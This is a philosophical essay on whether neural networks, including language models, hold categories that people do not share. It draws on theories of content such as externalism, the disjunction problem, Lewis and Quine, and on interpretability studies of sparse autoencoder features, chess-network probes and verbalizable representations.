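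Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even Kripke required a speaker who borrows a name to intend to keep its earlier reference. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight, and see no clear argument that models lack it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that even a slight intention requires a concept that the speaker acquired with the name and that explains her later use of it. To use an ambiguous word, a speaker also needs a more specific intention than the intention to speak as others do.

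Koch defends a Kripkean view on which models can inherit the reference of names and kind words from their training data if their design and training meet certain conditions. Grindrod applies Evans's and Millikan's theories to language models without requiring an intention to defer. In their book, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the relevant information in its training data. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer is the dominant source for "Muhammad", a system that tells another Muhammad his credit score will be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem if the system has a single state for the name, but less so if its later layers distinguish one Muhammad from another. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects do not represent their causes.

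Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to photocopiers, which preserve the meaning of a page without intending anything, and think that models are causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining that the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and that the statistics of the text were unchanged. The model would probably learn the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that it is not sensitive to what the text means.

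This may defeat the comparison with photocopiers, but it does not refute externalism. Oscar and his Twin Earth duplicate are the same inside, yet "water" means something different for each of them. An externalist can likewise say that the model's outputs mean one thing in our world and would mean another in a world where people spoke English\*.

If the externalists are right, a model can say that Lucie is high risk without intending to. But their reply does not give a literal meaning to a label for a category that people do not share, because such a label has no earlier use to take its meaning from.

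### Pretending that an output has a meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain how people learn things from meaningless sentences. They adapt an example of Putnam's, in which an ant leaves a trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail can read it as if a competent speaker had written it, while knowing that nobody did. They call the meaning people attribute through this pretence *ersatz meaning*.

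If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, people naturally suppose that "bat" stands for the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation we can expect to improve our knowledge most. Cappelen and Dever use a similar principle to argue that outputs really have meanings, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye see no clear reason for this stronger claim.

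Ersatz meaning gives an unshared category content only for our purposes, by replacing the category with a familiar one. Epidemiologists can pretend that a flag means something is shortening a patient's life, but they can pretend it means the patient is a case of trell only if they can already think about trell, at least through a borrowed word.

### From outputs to internal states

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion is about outputs. Their first premise could not apply to every internal state, because if a thought needed an intention to give it content, that intention would need another intention to give it content, and so on without end. Sita's concept of the animal helps give her word its content, but she did not have to intend the concept to have the content it has.

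They say implicit beliefs contain internal units that correspond to things, and that the properties of these units vary systematically with the properties of those things. A state in the data-mining system might meet this condition for trell, and so could represent trell even if the flag it caused had no literal meaning.

However, their second premise does apply to the internals of language models. If a model's implicit beliefs could only be about tokens, an unfamiliar category inside it would be a category of texts, not of the things the texts describe. A feature active for both deceptive promises and deceptive cadences in music would represent some pattern in the descriptions of them. People might lack a concept for that pattern too, so an unshared category would still have content, though different content.

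Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that a state's role within a network could be enough to give it content. Some philosophers think that a speaker means *and* by a word if she follows the right rules for it, such as inferring each of two claims from their combination. But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern if it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the digits may stand for nothing except high and low voltage. This is a good objection to explaining content by internal structure alone, but it is weaker against teleosemantics, which also considers how training connected the structure to the world.

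### Categories as tools for prediction

Instrumentalists think talk of a machine's categories is a useful way to predict what it will do, and that it is a mistake to look for a further fact about whether it really has them. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, compares this with a debate about human beliefs that Daniel Dennett described in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". Jerry Fodor thought beliefs correspond directly to physical items in the brain. Dennett and Davidson thought they do not, but that they are useful enough for predicting behaviour to count as real. Richard Rorty thought people who attribute beliefs are really saying something about their own ways of describing behaviour, and Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs with better concepts. One could take any of these positions about the categories in a network.

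Goedecke supports a cautious position by comparing a probe to a mind-reader who knows German and examines the brain of someone who does not. By combining the brain's responses to particular letters, the mind-reader might find a complicated pattern that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb. The person still cannot recognise verbs, because the knowledge of German is in the mind-reader's method. A sufficiently powerful probe could similarly find almost any concept in a language model. Researchers therefore limit the power of their probes and test whether strengthening or weakening a pattern changes what the model does.

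One can accept this test without being an instrumentalist. Goedecke writes that a pattern exists only insofar as it is useful for prediction, but adds that a realist could treat usefulness as evidence that the pattern tracks something real. If nobody has yet found a use for an unshared category, a realist can say that it has content people have not discovered, whereas for an instrumentalist there may be nothing to discover.

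Instrumentalists also need to say which predictions count. If "has recently moved house" predicts SmartCredit's labels better than "high risk" does, interpreting the labels that way makes them true, and Lucie cannot complain that hers was a mistake. One could reply that the bank also uses the labels to judge borrowers, and that "high risk" is the more useful interpretation for that. But then the label's content depends on the interpreter's purpose.

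Researchers might predict the trell flags from the activity of a numbered feature without attributing any content to it. Attributing content would be useful if it helped them predict which new patients, birds or weather systems would activate the feature, but no human concept does this well. A second machine with the same category might make these predictions easily. An instrumentalist can therefore say that the feature has content if they count usefulness to machines, but not if they count only usefulness to people.

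## Whether an unshared category has a definite meaning

Even if the state behind the trell flags represents something, a theory of content still has to determine what it represents, and to separate the inputs it represents correctly from those that merely set it off. In an example from Jerry Fodor, someone on a dark night sees a cow, takes it for a horse and thinks "horse". Horses and cows on dark nights both cause such thoughts, so the theory has to explain why the thought means *horse* and not *horse or cow on a dark night*. If it meant the latter, the person would have made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. It arises for every state, because one can always join everything that sets a state off with "or".

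People can settle what a familiar category covers by naming the target. If a hospital buys a system to detect pneumonia and the system also flags patients who have pacemakers but not pneumonia, those flags are false alarms, because the hospital asked for pneumonia. People can't settle an unshared category this way, because nobody asked for it or has a word for it.

### Sixty firings at a new hospital

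An invented example shows the difficulty precisely. A network learns from old scans to predict which patients will die within a year. In training, one of its units learns to fire for every patient with a certain condition, C, and for no one else. C is real and dangerous, but people have no concept of it, so "C" is only a label. By chance, one make of scanner, M, had been used on a few of these patients and never on anyone without C.

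The network is then used in a new hospital, where the unit fires for 100 patients. Forty of them have C, and the other 60 don't have C but were scanned on M. The unit doesn't fire for anyone else in the hospital, and none of those patients has C or was scanned on M. If the unit means C, 60 of its 100 firings are errors, but if it means "C or scanned on M", none are. Both interpretations fit the old files perfectly because they covered exactly the same patients there.

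The doctors could not describe the case this way, because they cannot check who has C. They might later notice that many of the forty died and most of the sixty recovered. That would show that the network's predictions were wrong for the sixty, but not that the unit was wrong. The unit might have correctly registered "C or scanned on M", and the later layers might have wrongly treated this as a sign of danger.

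### What theories of content imply

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. C and M both cause the unit to fire, so the unit represents either one. It then makes no errors at the new hospital, and by the same reasoning no state could ever be wrong. Fred Dretske therefore counted only the causes that operated while a system was learning. Every firing in training came from a patient with C, so the unit means C and the sixty firings are errors. Fodor objected that this makes meaning depend too much on which patients happened to turn up. If M had scanned a patient without C in those years, the unit would have fired for that patient too. A defender of Dretske can reply that with enough such patients, training would have removed the response to M. But then what the unit means depends on whether we imagine one such patient or enough of them to change the weights.

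Fodor himself proposed that errors depend on correct responses, and not the other way round. Cows at night cause thoughts of horses only because horses do. Whether this makes the sixty firings errors depends on how the unit works. If M's scans have a blur that resembles the mark C leaves, removing the unit's response to the mark would also remove its response to M, but researchers could teach the unit to ignore the blur and still respond to C. The sixty firings would then be errors. But if the unit has separate connections for the mark and for a logo that M prints in the corner of each image, researchers could cut either connection and leave the other working. Neither response would depend on the other, so Fodor's theory would give no reason to call the sixty firings errors. This is odd, because relying on a logo seems at least as much a mistake as responding to a blur that looks like the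 mark.

According to teleosemantics, the unit's content depends on what training selected it to do, but responding to C and responding to "C or scanned on M" reduced the training error by the same amount. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply that C killed the patients and the scanner did not, so training kept the unit because it responded to C. On this view, the unit made sixty errors. The reply assumes that the outcome in the old files depended on C and not on M. That might be false if the files recorded doctors' opinions instead of deaths, as SmartCredit's files recorded assessors' scores.

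Consumer-based theories derive a unit's meaning from whatever uses its output. On Millikan's version, the state represents what has to be the case for its users to succeed in the normal way. If later layers use the unit to raise a patient's estimated risk, they succeed when the patient has C and fail when M merely scanned the patient, so the sixty firings are again errors. But other units might use the same output to correct for M's blur, which would work only if M had taken the scan. The theory therefore gives the unit a definite meaning only if it has a single consumer, or several that require the same thing.

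Researchers who study real networks use more practical conditions, but these do not settle what the unit represents either. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three. The activity must carry information about a property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by copying activity from one input into another. In training, the unit carries equally good information about C and about "C or scanned on M", but at the new hospital it carries better information about "C or scanned on M". Suppose researchers copy the unit's activity from a patient with C into the network's run on a patient with neither C nor a scan from M. If the network then predicts an early death, it has misrepresented the patient on both interpretations, so the third condition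 does not decide between them. The condition about use might favour C, because the network would predict deaths better at the new hospital if it ignored M. But this argument relies on the task that people set, and many features of a language model do not serve such a definite task.

### Lewis and natural properties

David Lewis proposed in 1983 that the world helps determine content. Some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that the things that share them resemble one another and behave alike. Having negative charge is a natural property, unlike being grue. When several interpretations fit the use of a word equally well, Lewis held, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. "C or scanned on M" is less natural than C because it joins a condition of the body to a make of scanner, so on this view the unit means C and there are sixty errors. The proposal suits unshared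 categories unusually well because a property can be natural even if nobody has a concept of it.

It assumes that the ranking of properties does not just reflect the vocabulary people start from. Goodman's point about "grue" and "bleen" applies here. If D means "C or scanned on M" and E means "C or not scanned on M", then a patient has C exactly when D and E both apply, so C looks like a compound in a language that begins with D and E. Lewis would answer that D and E are less natural whatever language one speaks. Many philosophers accept this, but no experiment on the network could confirm it.

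Lewis's followers also have to say how poor a fit naturalness can make up for. In the old files the two interpretations fit equally well, so naturalness only breaks a tie. At the new hospital, "C" fits 40 of the 100 firings and "C or scanned on M" fits all of them. If only 4 of the 100 patients had C, it would be much harder to insist that the unit meant C, but the theory does not specify how few is too few.

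A more serious problem here is that an unshared category might not be natural at all. SmartCredit's mixture of online groups, addresses and card payments may be an example. A preference for natural properties would lead us to interpret the network as tracking a similar but more natural property. We would then describe it as making errors about that property when it was sorting customers consistently by its own. So the proposal gives its most definite answers about machines whose categories match real kinds, and its answers about other machines are probably wrong.

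### Quine's rabbit

W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that meaning is indefinite even among people. A linguist studying an unknown language sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker say "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit the occasion equally well, because whenever one is present, so are the other two. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one wouldn't settle the matter, because the linguist would also have to translate the word for "same", and a rival translation could render it differently. Quine's thesis of the *indeterminacy of translation* is that incompatible translations can fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that there is no further fact about which is right.

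Quine's rival interpretations always apply together, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts and stages of one. C and "C or scanned on M" apply to different cases at the new hospital, where the difficulty is saying which firings are mistakes. Quine thought indeterminacy would remain even if we knew all the physical facts, so on his view researchers could not remove it by inspecting a network. He also thought it affected our understanding of our neighbours. If he was right, the meaning of an unshared category is in principle no less definite than that of the English word "rabbit".

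In practice the machine case is harder in two ways. First, the linguist starts with "rabbit" because people everywhere take an interest in whole animals and because English has the word. An unshared category has no such word, and there is no reason to expect the network to group things as people do. Second, people correct themselves. Someone who walks up to the cow will say that it wasn't a horse after all, which is good evidence that calling it a horse was a mistake by the speaker's own standard. Researchers have no such evidence for a network whose training has ended, because its earlier firings are never corrected. But they can run the network on any scan, cut single connections and retrain copies, so they can answer questions about its workings that the linguist could never answer about a speaker.

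The lack of correction matters most, because correction could make a firing an error independently of people's purposes. If nothing else supplies a standard, it is reasonable to say that there is no fact about whether the sixty firings are mistakes. The unit can still have partly definite content. In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that relativity later distinguished, and that a sentence containing it was true if it was true of both and false if it was false of both. If the unit likewise stands partly for C and partly for "C or scanned on M", its forty firings for patients with C are correct, the sixty are neither correct nor incorrect, and a firing for a patient with neither C nor a scan from M would be an error.

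### The strong feature hypothesis

By assumption, the invented example has one unit to interpret. In real language models, researchers look for features, but they disagree about how much of a network consists of them. The *strong feature hypothesis* is that everything a network computes is an operation on directions in its activity, and that each direction represents one thing people can understand. There is much better evidence for a weaker hypothesis, that networks represent some properties as directions.

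Even if networks work with directions, people may not be able to understand all of them, as a believer in unshared categories would expect. This is hard to distinguish from the possibility that networks do not work with directions throughout, because in both cases researchers will find activity they cannot describe. Daniel Dennett gave a reason to take the second possibility seriously. He recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". No part of the program contained that rule, and the tendency came from how its parts worked together. A network might likewise sort patients by a category that no single direction in it represents.

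If the hypothesis is right about directions, there should be a correct list of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a result of this kind. Suppose a fixed stock of features can describe every state of a network, with only a few active at a time, and those features occur in enough different combinations. Then any smaller stock that describes the states exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They illustrate the idea with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person would need a second word that takes the sidewalk away, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" serve better. Their criterion is similar to Lewis's preference for natural properties, but it measures economy instead of resemblance. Whether real networks meet the theorem's conditions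 is an empirical question, and an obvious test is whether sparse autoencoders keep finding the same features.

### The same network, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each of the roughly 33,000 features in one with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the directions that detect it and the directions that rebuild it both matched to within about 45 degrees, which is close in a space where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. With autoencoders of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30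 per cent were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one.

Features that don't recur across training runs can still look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other run responded to parts of longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network uses.

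Later work found a clearer pattern. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of them. More training reduced this unstable group until it levelled off at around 8 per cent. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared. An automatic system could still produce convincing descriptions of the random network's features, so a good description is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned.

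Instability also depends heavily on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70m at each of three settings. When they let 64 features be active at once, 64 per cent of features recurred in all three runs. This fell to 56 per cent with 128 active features and to 3 per cent with 256, partly because most features hardly ever fired at that last setting. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, although it rebuilt GPT-2's activity less accurately.

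Two autoencoders can also rebuild the activity about equally well while dividing it differently. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared autoencoders for the model Gemma-2-2B with one designed for 500 million tokens of text. An autoencoder that received 5 million tokens rebuilt the activity nearly as well, but only 2 per cent of its features closely matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Similarly, a unit's good fit with past cases does not determine its meaning.

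### Features that split

When researchers train a larger autoencoder, a single feature for a broad topic may also be replaced by several for narrower ones. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reports that small autoencoders miss information that larger ones capture, but that features of the larger ones often break down into combinations of features from the smaller. If the features in each list can be described as compounds of features in the other, neither list is obviously the basic one. This is Goodman's point again, though here nobody designed the vocabularies to illustrate it.

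Peng and colleagues think much of this splitting is temporary. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions, while an older statistical method usually produced no shared directions.

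An example from Peng and colleagues shows how a tool can produce a category that looks alien. In their smallest autoencoder, one feature responded to nearly all inputs beginning with "a". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature still responded to all inputs beginning with "ah", but to only 24 per cent of those beginning with "ab" and 34 per cent of those beginning with "ap", which now had their own features. Anyone who studied only this autoencoder might conclude that the network had a strange category of words beginning with "a", with certain exceptions. At much larger sizes, a feature for "a" in general returned. The splitting also disappeared when the smaller autoencoders were allowed to use more features at once, so it probably came from the autoencoders' limits. These results weaken the claim that larger autoencoders only divide the same activity more finely, but they do not prove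 that basic features exist, and about 30 per cent of the directions did not persist.

### Features that do little

A feature can closely follow a pattern in the input and still make almost no difference to what the network does. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing features from the rebuilt activity, feeding the result back into GPT-2 and measuring how much worse it predicted the next word. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, against 0.44 per cent). Removing the unstable features still did only modest harm, much less than removing the stable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words.

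A learned category has to affect what the system does, so a feature with no effect would not be one, even if it sorted the inputs neatly. But this experiment measured average effects over ordinary text, and an unshared category could easily be rare. A feature that fires for one patient in ten thousand would hardly change an average, even if it determined the prediction for that patient.

### What instability shows about the network

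The instability between runs shows that accurate reconstruction with few active features does not, under the usual training methods, determine a single list of features. The network's own categories do not vary between runs, because all these comparisons use the same network. The network might have definite features that the tool sometimes misses. Or there might be no privileged way to divide some parts of its activity, just as different sets of variables can describe one physical system equally well.

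Gerasimov and colleagues give evidence that the latter is true of some unstable features. These features rarely recur individually, but together they fill much the same region of the space in every run. In a test with artificial data, the researchers placed 20 known features in a shared plane and 80 outside it. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, though all of them were real. A feature that fails to recur may therefore still be real. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, likewise reports that often fewer than half of features survive a change of starting weights, but that broader clusters of related features may be more consistent.

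The instability makes it harder to treat a feature's number as the name of something in the network. Researchers can still designate a direction without interpreting it, as Pierucci and colleagues propose, because anyone can write the direction down and measure it again. But a single autoencoder cannot establish that the direction functions as a unit in the network.

Nor does stability settle what a feature means. Lim and colleagues found that matched features fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, but two features can agree on all the available data and differ elsewhere. An identity that Peng and colleagues use shows how this could happen in the hospital. Suppose the network's activity for a patient contains a direction *a* with strength *c*, which is positive when the patient has C, and a direction *b* with strength *m*, which is positive when M took the scan. Then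 for any positive number λ,

*ca + mb = (c + λm)a + m(b − λa).*

The two sides describe the same activity with different features. In the old files, *m* was positive only when *c* was, so a feature with strength *c* and one with strength *c + λm* fire for exactly the same patients. For the sixty patients at the new hospital, *c* is zero and *m* is positive, so the first feature does not fire and the second does. An autoencoder trained on the old scans could find either feature, and might find the same one every time. Scans of the sixty would favour the first, because it describes them with one active feature instead of two. But this would show only that C and M are separate in the network's activity. The original unit would still fire for all 100 patients, and researchers would still need a theory of content to say whether sixty of those firings were mistakes.

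## Whether trained models contain such categories

The hospital's condition C and trell are invented. Philosophers can use invented examples to ask what such a category would mean, but only research on trained networks can show whether any network has one.

Pierucci and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe how researchers might look for a real case. They use M for the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains,

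*X = M \ H*,

contains the unshared categories, which they call *xeno-representations*. Human concepts that the model lacks fall outside M altogether. A lot depends on the word "adequately". "An expectation overturned" roughly fits their imagined feature for deceptive promises and deceptive cadences. The feature therefore belongs to H on a lenient standard and to X on a strict one, and they do not say how strict the standard should be.

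### What would count as finding one

To be a candidate for a category that people do not share, a structure inside a model must meet three criteria. First, researchers must be able to identify it reliably across a range of contexts. Second, changing it must change what the model computes or does. Third, attempts to describe it in human terms must produce weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself stays the same.

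Menon and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that correlated with intelligible properties of the input but had little influence on the computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite this finding to support the requirement that a structure have an effect. To test for an effect, researchers can strengthen or suppress the structure and compare the result with that of altering a random direction by a similar amount. They should run this test on fresh data, because anyone who searches through thousands of features will find some striking effects by chance. The effect need not make sense to people. It could be a higher probability that the first and fifteenth words of the output both contain the letter "a".

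The paper reports no confirmed case, and its examples of unshared categories are all hypothetical. One of them, the "echoid", does not fit the definition. It is a feature that makes distant words in the output more likely to share some peculiarity of spelling. People can describe it completely, as the paper acknowledges, so it belongs to H. A more promising example is a model in which several apparently unrelated internal states are interchangeable, so that replacing one with another hardly affects what the model does next. Researchers could measure this precisely and still have no idea what the states have in common.

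Even then, researchers might fail to describe a feature for an ordinary reason. The feature might be a blend of two familiar ones, or follow a long rule made up of familiar conditions. The researchers might also lack specialist knowledge. Someone who had never studied harmony, for example, could not describe a feature for deceptive cadences. Poor description is therefore a good criterion for choosing candidates, but researchers would have to rule out these explanations before calling a category unshared.

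### The counting argument

To show that there is room for such categories, Pierucci and colleagues compare the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. They treat a *property* as any set of internal states of the network. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one could number all such strings 1, 2, 3 and so on. If Z is the set of possible states and D is the set of properties that have a description, then D has no more members than the whole numbers do. But if Z is infinite, a theorem of Georg Cantor's implies that its subsets outnumber the whole numbers:

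*|D| ≤ |ℕ| < |P(Z)|*,

where P(Z) is the set of all subsets of Z. So some properties have no finite description at all.

A real network has only finitely many states, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. Every property therefore has a finite description, if only a list of the states that have it, but most properties have no short one. For example, ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. A property includes or leaves out each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. Specifying a property state by state takes 1,024 binary digits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ binary strings with fewer than 1,014 digits, so fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that is more than ten digits shorter than the state-by-state one.

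All of this is also true of ten light switches on a wall, but nobody would infer that the wall contains concepts beyond human understanding, because nothing in the house responds to most of those properties. It may be that nothing in a network responds to most of its properties either. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model represents.

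A network's own categories are very untypical of properties in general. At 32 binary digits each, SmartCredit's 150,000 or so weights take up roughly as much data as the text of a long novel. Together with a short program that runs the network and a phrase such as "the customers for whom this unit's output exceeds 13,000", they describe a category exactly. A typical property of a layer of 128 units would take about 10³⁸ digits to specify, even if each unit could only be on or off. So every category that SmartCredit uses is among the tiny minority of properties with a comparatively short description, and none is among the indescribable properties whose existence follows from Cantor's theorem.

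People could designate the category with a list of numbers as long as a novel and apply it with a computer without grasping it, because reading the numbers would not teach them what the customers have in common. The counting argument therefore leaves open whether any network uses a category that people cannot grasp.

Pierucci and colleagues use a more concrete example to suggest that unfamiliar distinctions are likely. If a model represents both love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as points in one space, there is a point halfway between them for which people have no concept. They say this point matters only if the model does something systematic there. Even if researchers pushed the model's activity to that point and its writing about relationships began to focus heavily on consistency and proof, this would not show that the model had learned a category, because the push might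 put the network in a state it never enters when it reads ordinary text. A learned category should also occur without the researchers' intervention.

### Whether researchers find only what they look for

When researchers look inside language models, they mostly find things they recognise, such as sentiment, place names and a tendency to refuse requests. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. They explain it by bias in the methods. Their examples include probes, which need labels, and Network Dissection, which compares each unit of an image network with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. Similarly, a researcher who wants a "persona vector" begins by describing a character trait in English. None of these methods can discover a category that nobody has named.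 Sparse autoencoders could, but researchers tend to judge the results by whether people can describe them.

This criticism is fair, so the success of probes isn't evidence for or against unshared categories. The findings are puzzling only to someone who expected most of a model's categories to be unfamiliar, and the large number of possible distinctions is no reason to expect that. Language models learn from human writing, so even unbiased methods might find mostly familiar categories.

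Counting the features that people can and cannot describe would not help much either. Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained network shows that some apparent successes at description are spurious, and the odd exceptions to Peng and colleagues' feature for words beginning with "a" show that some apparent failures are too.

Unfamiliar categories may be more common in systems that learn from something other than human writing. Smell is a good example, because languages differ sharply in how easily their speakers can name odours. The Principal Odor Map, produced by a neural network, places molecules with similar smells close together. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the map also predicts the neural and behavioural responses of distantly related animals to the molecules. A region of this map could correspond to a similarity that people can smell but have no word for. Whether people share that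 category depends on whether recognising a similarity is enough for having a concept. An electronic nose (an array of gas sensors) would be a clearer case of an unshared category if it distinguished chemicals that smell the same to everyone.

Unshared categories might also appear in systems that learn to cooperate with one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues, whose agents developed codes that gave near-perfect results on a shared task but were hard for people to interpret. In an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, agents that started with human language drifted away from it when they were rewarded only for success at the task. These results show that a signal can remain useful after people can no longer read it. However, an unreadable code may still have ordinary content, as the Linear B tablets did before they were deciphered. To find an unshared category in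 such a code, researchers would have to work out when the agents use each signal and then find that no human concept fits.

### Agreement between models

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical picture of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. If all capable systems converge in this way, perhaps they end up representing the world as people do, in which case they would not contain categories that people do not share.

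The evidence for this is weaker than it first seemed. Pierucci and colleagues report that Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the usual similarity measures for model size. This removed much of the evidence for a common overall arrangement, but items still tended to have the same close neighbours in different models. In two models, for instance, "dog" might be near "wolf" and "violin" near "cello", while the position of "dog" relative to "violin" differs. Gröger and colleagues call their more modest claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. The Representational Alignment Hypothesis, which Ramidi and Scharp reviewed in 2026, is a claim of the same kind. Ramidi and Scharp's caveat about shared algorithms and data applies to all three.

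Even if separately trained models converge on the same categories, those categories may not match any human concept. Similarly, many insects can see ultraviolet markings on flowers. If bees and butterflies respond to the same markings, that is good evidence that the markings are there, even though people cannot see them.

The measures of agreement are also too coarse to rule such categories out, because they average over many items. Two models, or a model and a person, could get a high score and still differ in a few categories. Agreement about which items are most alike also does not determine where one category ends and another begins. Russian and English speakers could agree completely about which shades of blue are most alike and still divide them differently.

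Pierucci and colleagues describe a different proposal, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that features shared by separately trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain, while features peculiar to one model need not match them. If this is right, convergence between models is some evidence that a category is familiar to people, and the best place to look for unshared categories is among features found in only one model, where they will be hard to tell from accidents of training. But a feature could match a brain response without matching a concept people have, because the brain also responds to differences that people never notice and could not describe.

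### A chess network

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for human concepts at different depths in a single chess network. The network has 270 million weights in 18 layers and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. They chose six strategic concepts from a collection of expert-labelled positions. These included control of the centre and the knight outpost, a well-protected square deep in the opponent's half. They then trained probes on the activity of layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 to distinguish positions that illustrate a concept from those that do not.

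The simpler probes were about 70 to 85 per cent accurate in layers 2 and 5, but usually only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15. The probes learned from pairs of positions, one with the concept and one without, so guessing would presumably score about 50 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which produce the strong moves, drift towards "alien" representations.

Accuracy does fall, but the conclusion goes well beyond that result. The probes tested for six concepts, and a player choosing a move also thinks about pins, forks and threats of checkmate. The deeper layers might represent these instead. A concept might also be less useful in those layers once the network has taken it into account. Similarly, the total of a column of expenses doesn't show which ones were for travel, but it is still a familiar kind of quantity. Since layer 15 is close to the end of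 the network, its activity may mostly concern the move the network is about to make. The experiment shows where some familiar concepts become harder to detect, but none of the probes identified a new category at that depth, so it doesn't show what replaces them.

The experiment also does not show that better players have concepts that are less like human ones. Lomasov and colleagues compared layers of one network, but they would need to compare stronger and weaker networks to test their claim about performance.

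Lomasov and colleagues tested the same concepts in Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in a random arrangement, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 84 to 72 per cent for knight outposts and from 77 to 73 per cent for control of the centre. Lomasov and colleagues take this to show that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts. This is plausible, especially as the network itself plays Chess960 far less well. If they are right, the network's category is something like "knight outpost in the kind of position that arises in ordinary chess", which is narrower than the human category but which people can still understand.

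The study's methods are more useful than its conclusion for finding categories that people do not share. One type of probe comes from Schut and colleagues, who used it to look for new concepts in the chess system AlphaZero and then tried to teach those concepts to people.

### What a model can put into words

Researchers can ask how much of a model's activity is connected with words at all, without choosing concepts to test for in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model. Its tool, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the words the model produces, immediately and later in the text. Averaging this effect over a thousand prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from the influence of one context. The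 method gives each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary a direction in the layer's activity. Moving the activity in that direction makes the model more disposed to say it.

Usually only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. It makes up at most 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activity.

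That small part strongly influences what the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and changed nothing else, the model answered "rugby". They then computed the model's full representation of various concepts by asking it to talk about each one and subtracting the average activity for a hundred others. Typically only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in such a representation lay in the J-space. Swapping this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder, adjusted to the same strength.

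In the experiment, over 90 per cent of the variation in the model's representations of familiar concepts lay outside the J-space. Activity outside the J-space can therefore still represent human concepts, so the result does not show that at least nine tenths of what goes on in the model lies beyond them. Variation also measures the size of the activity, not the number of categories in it.

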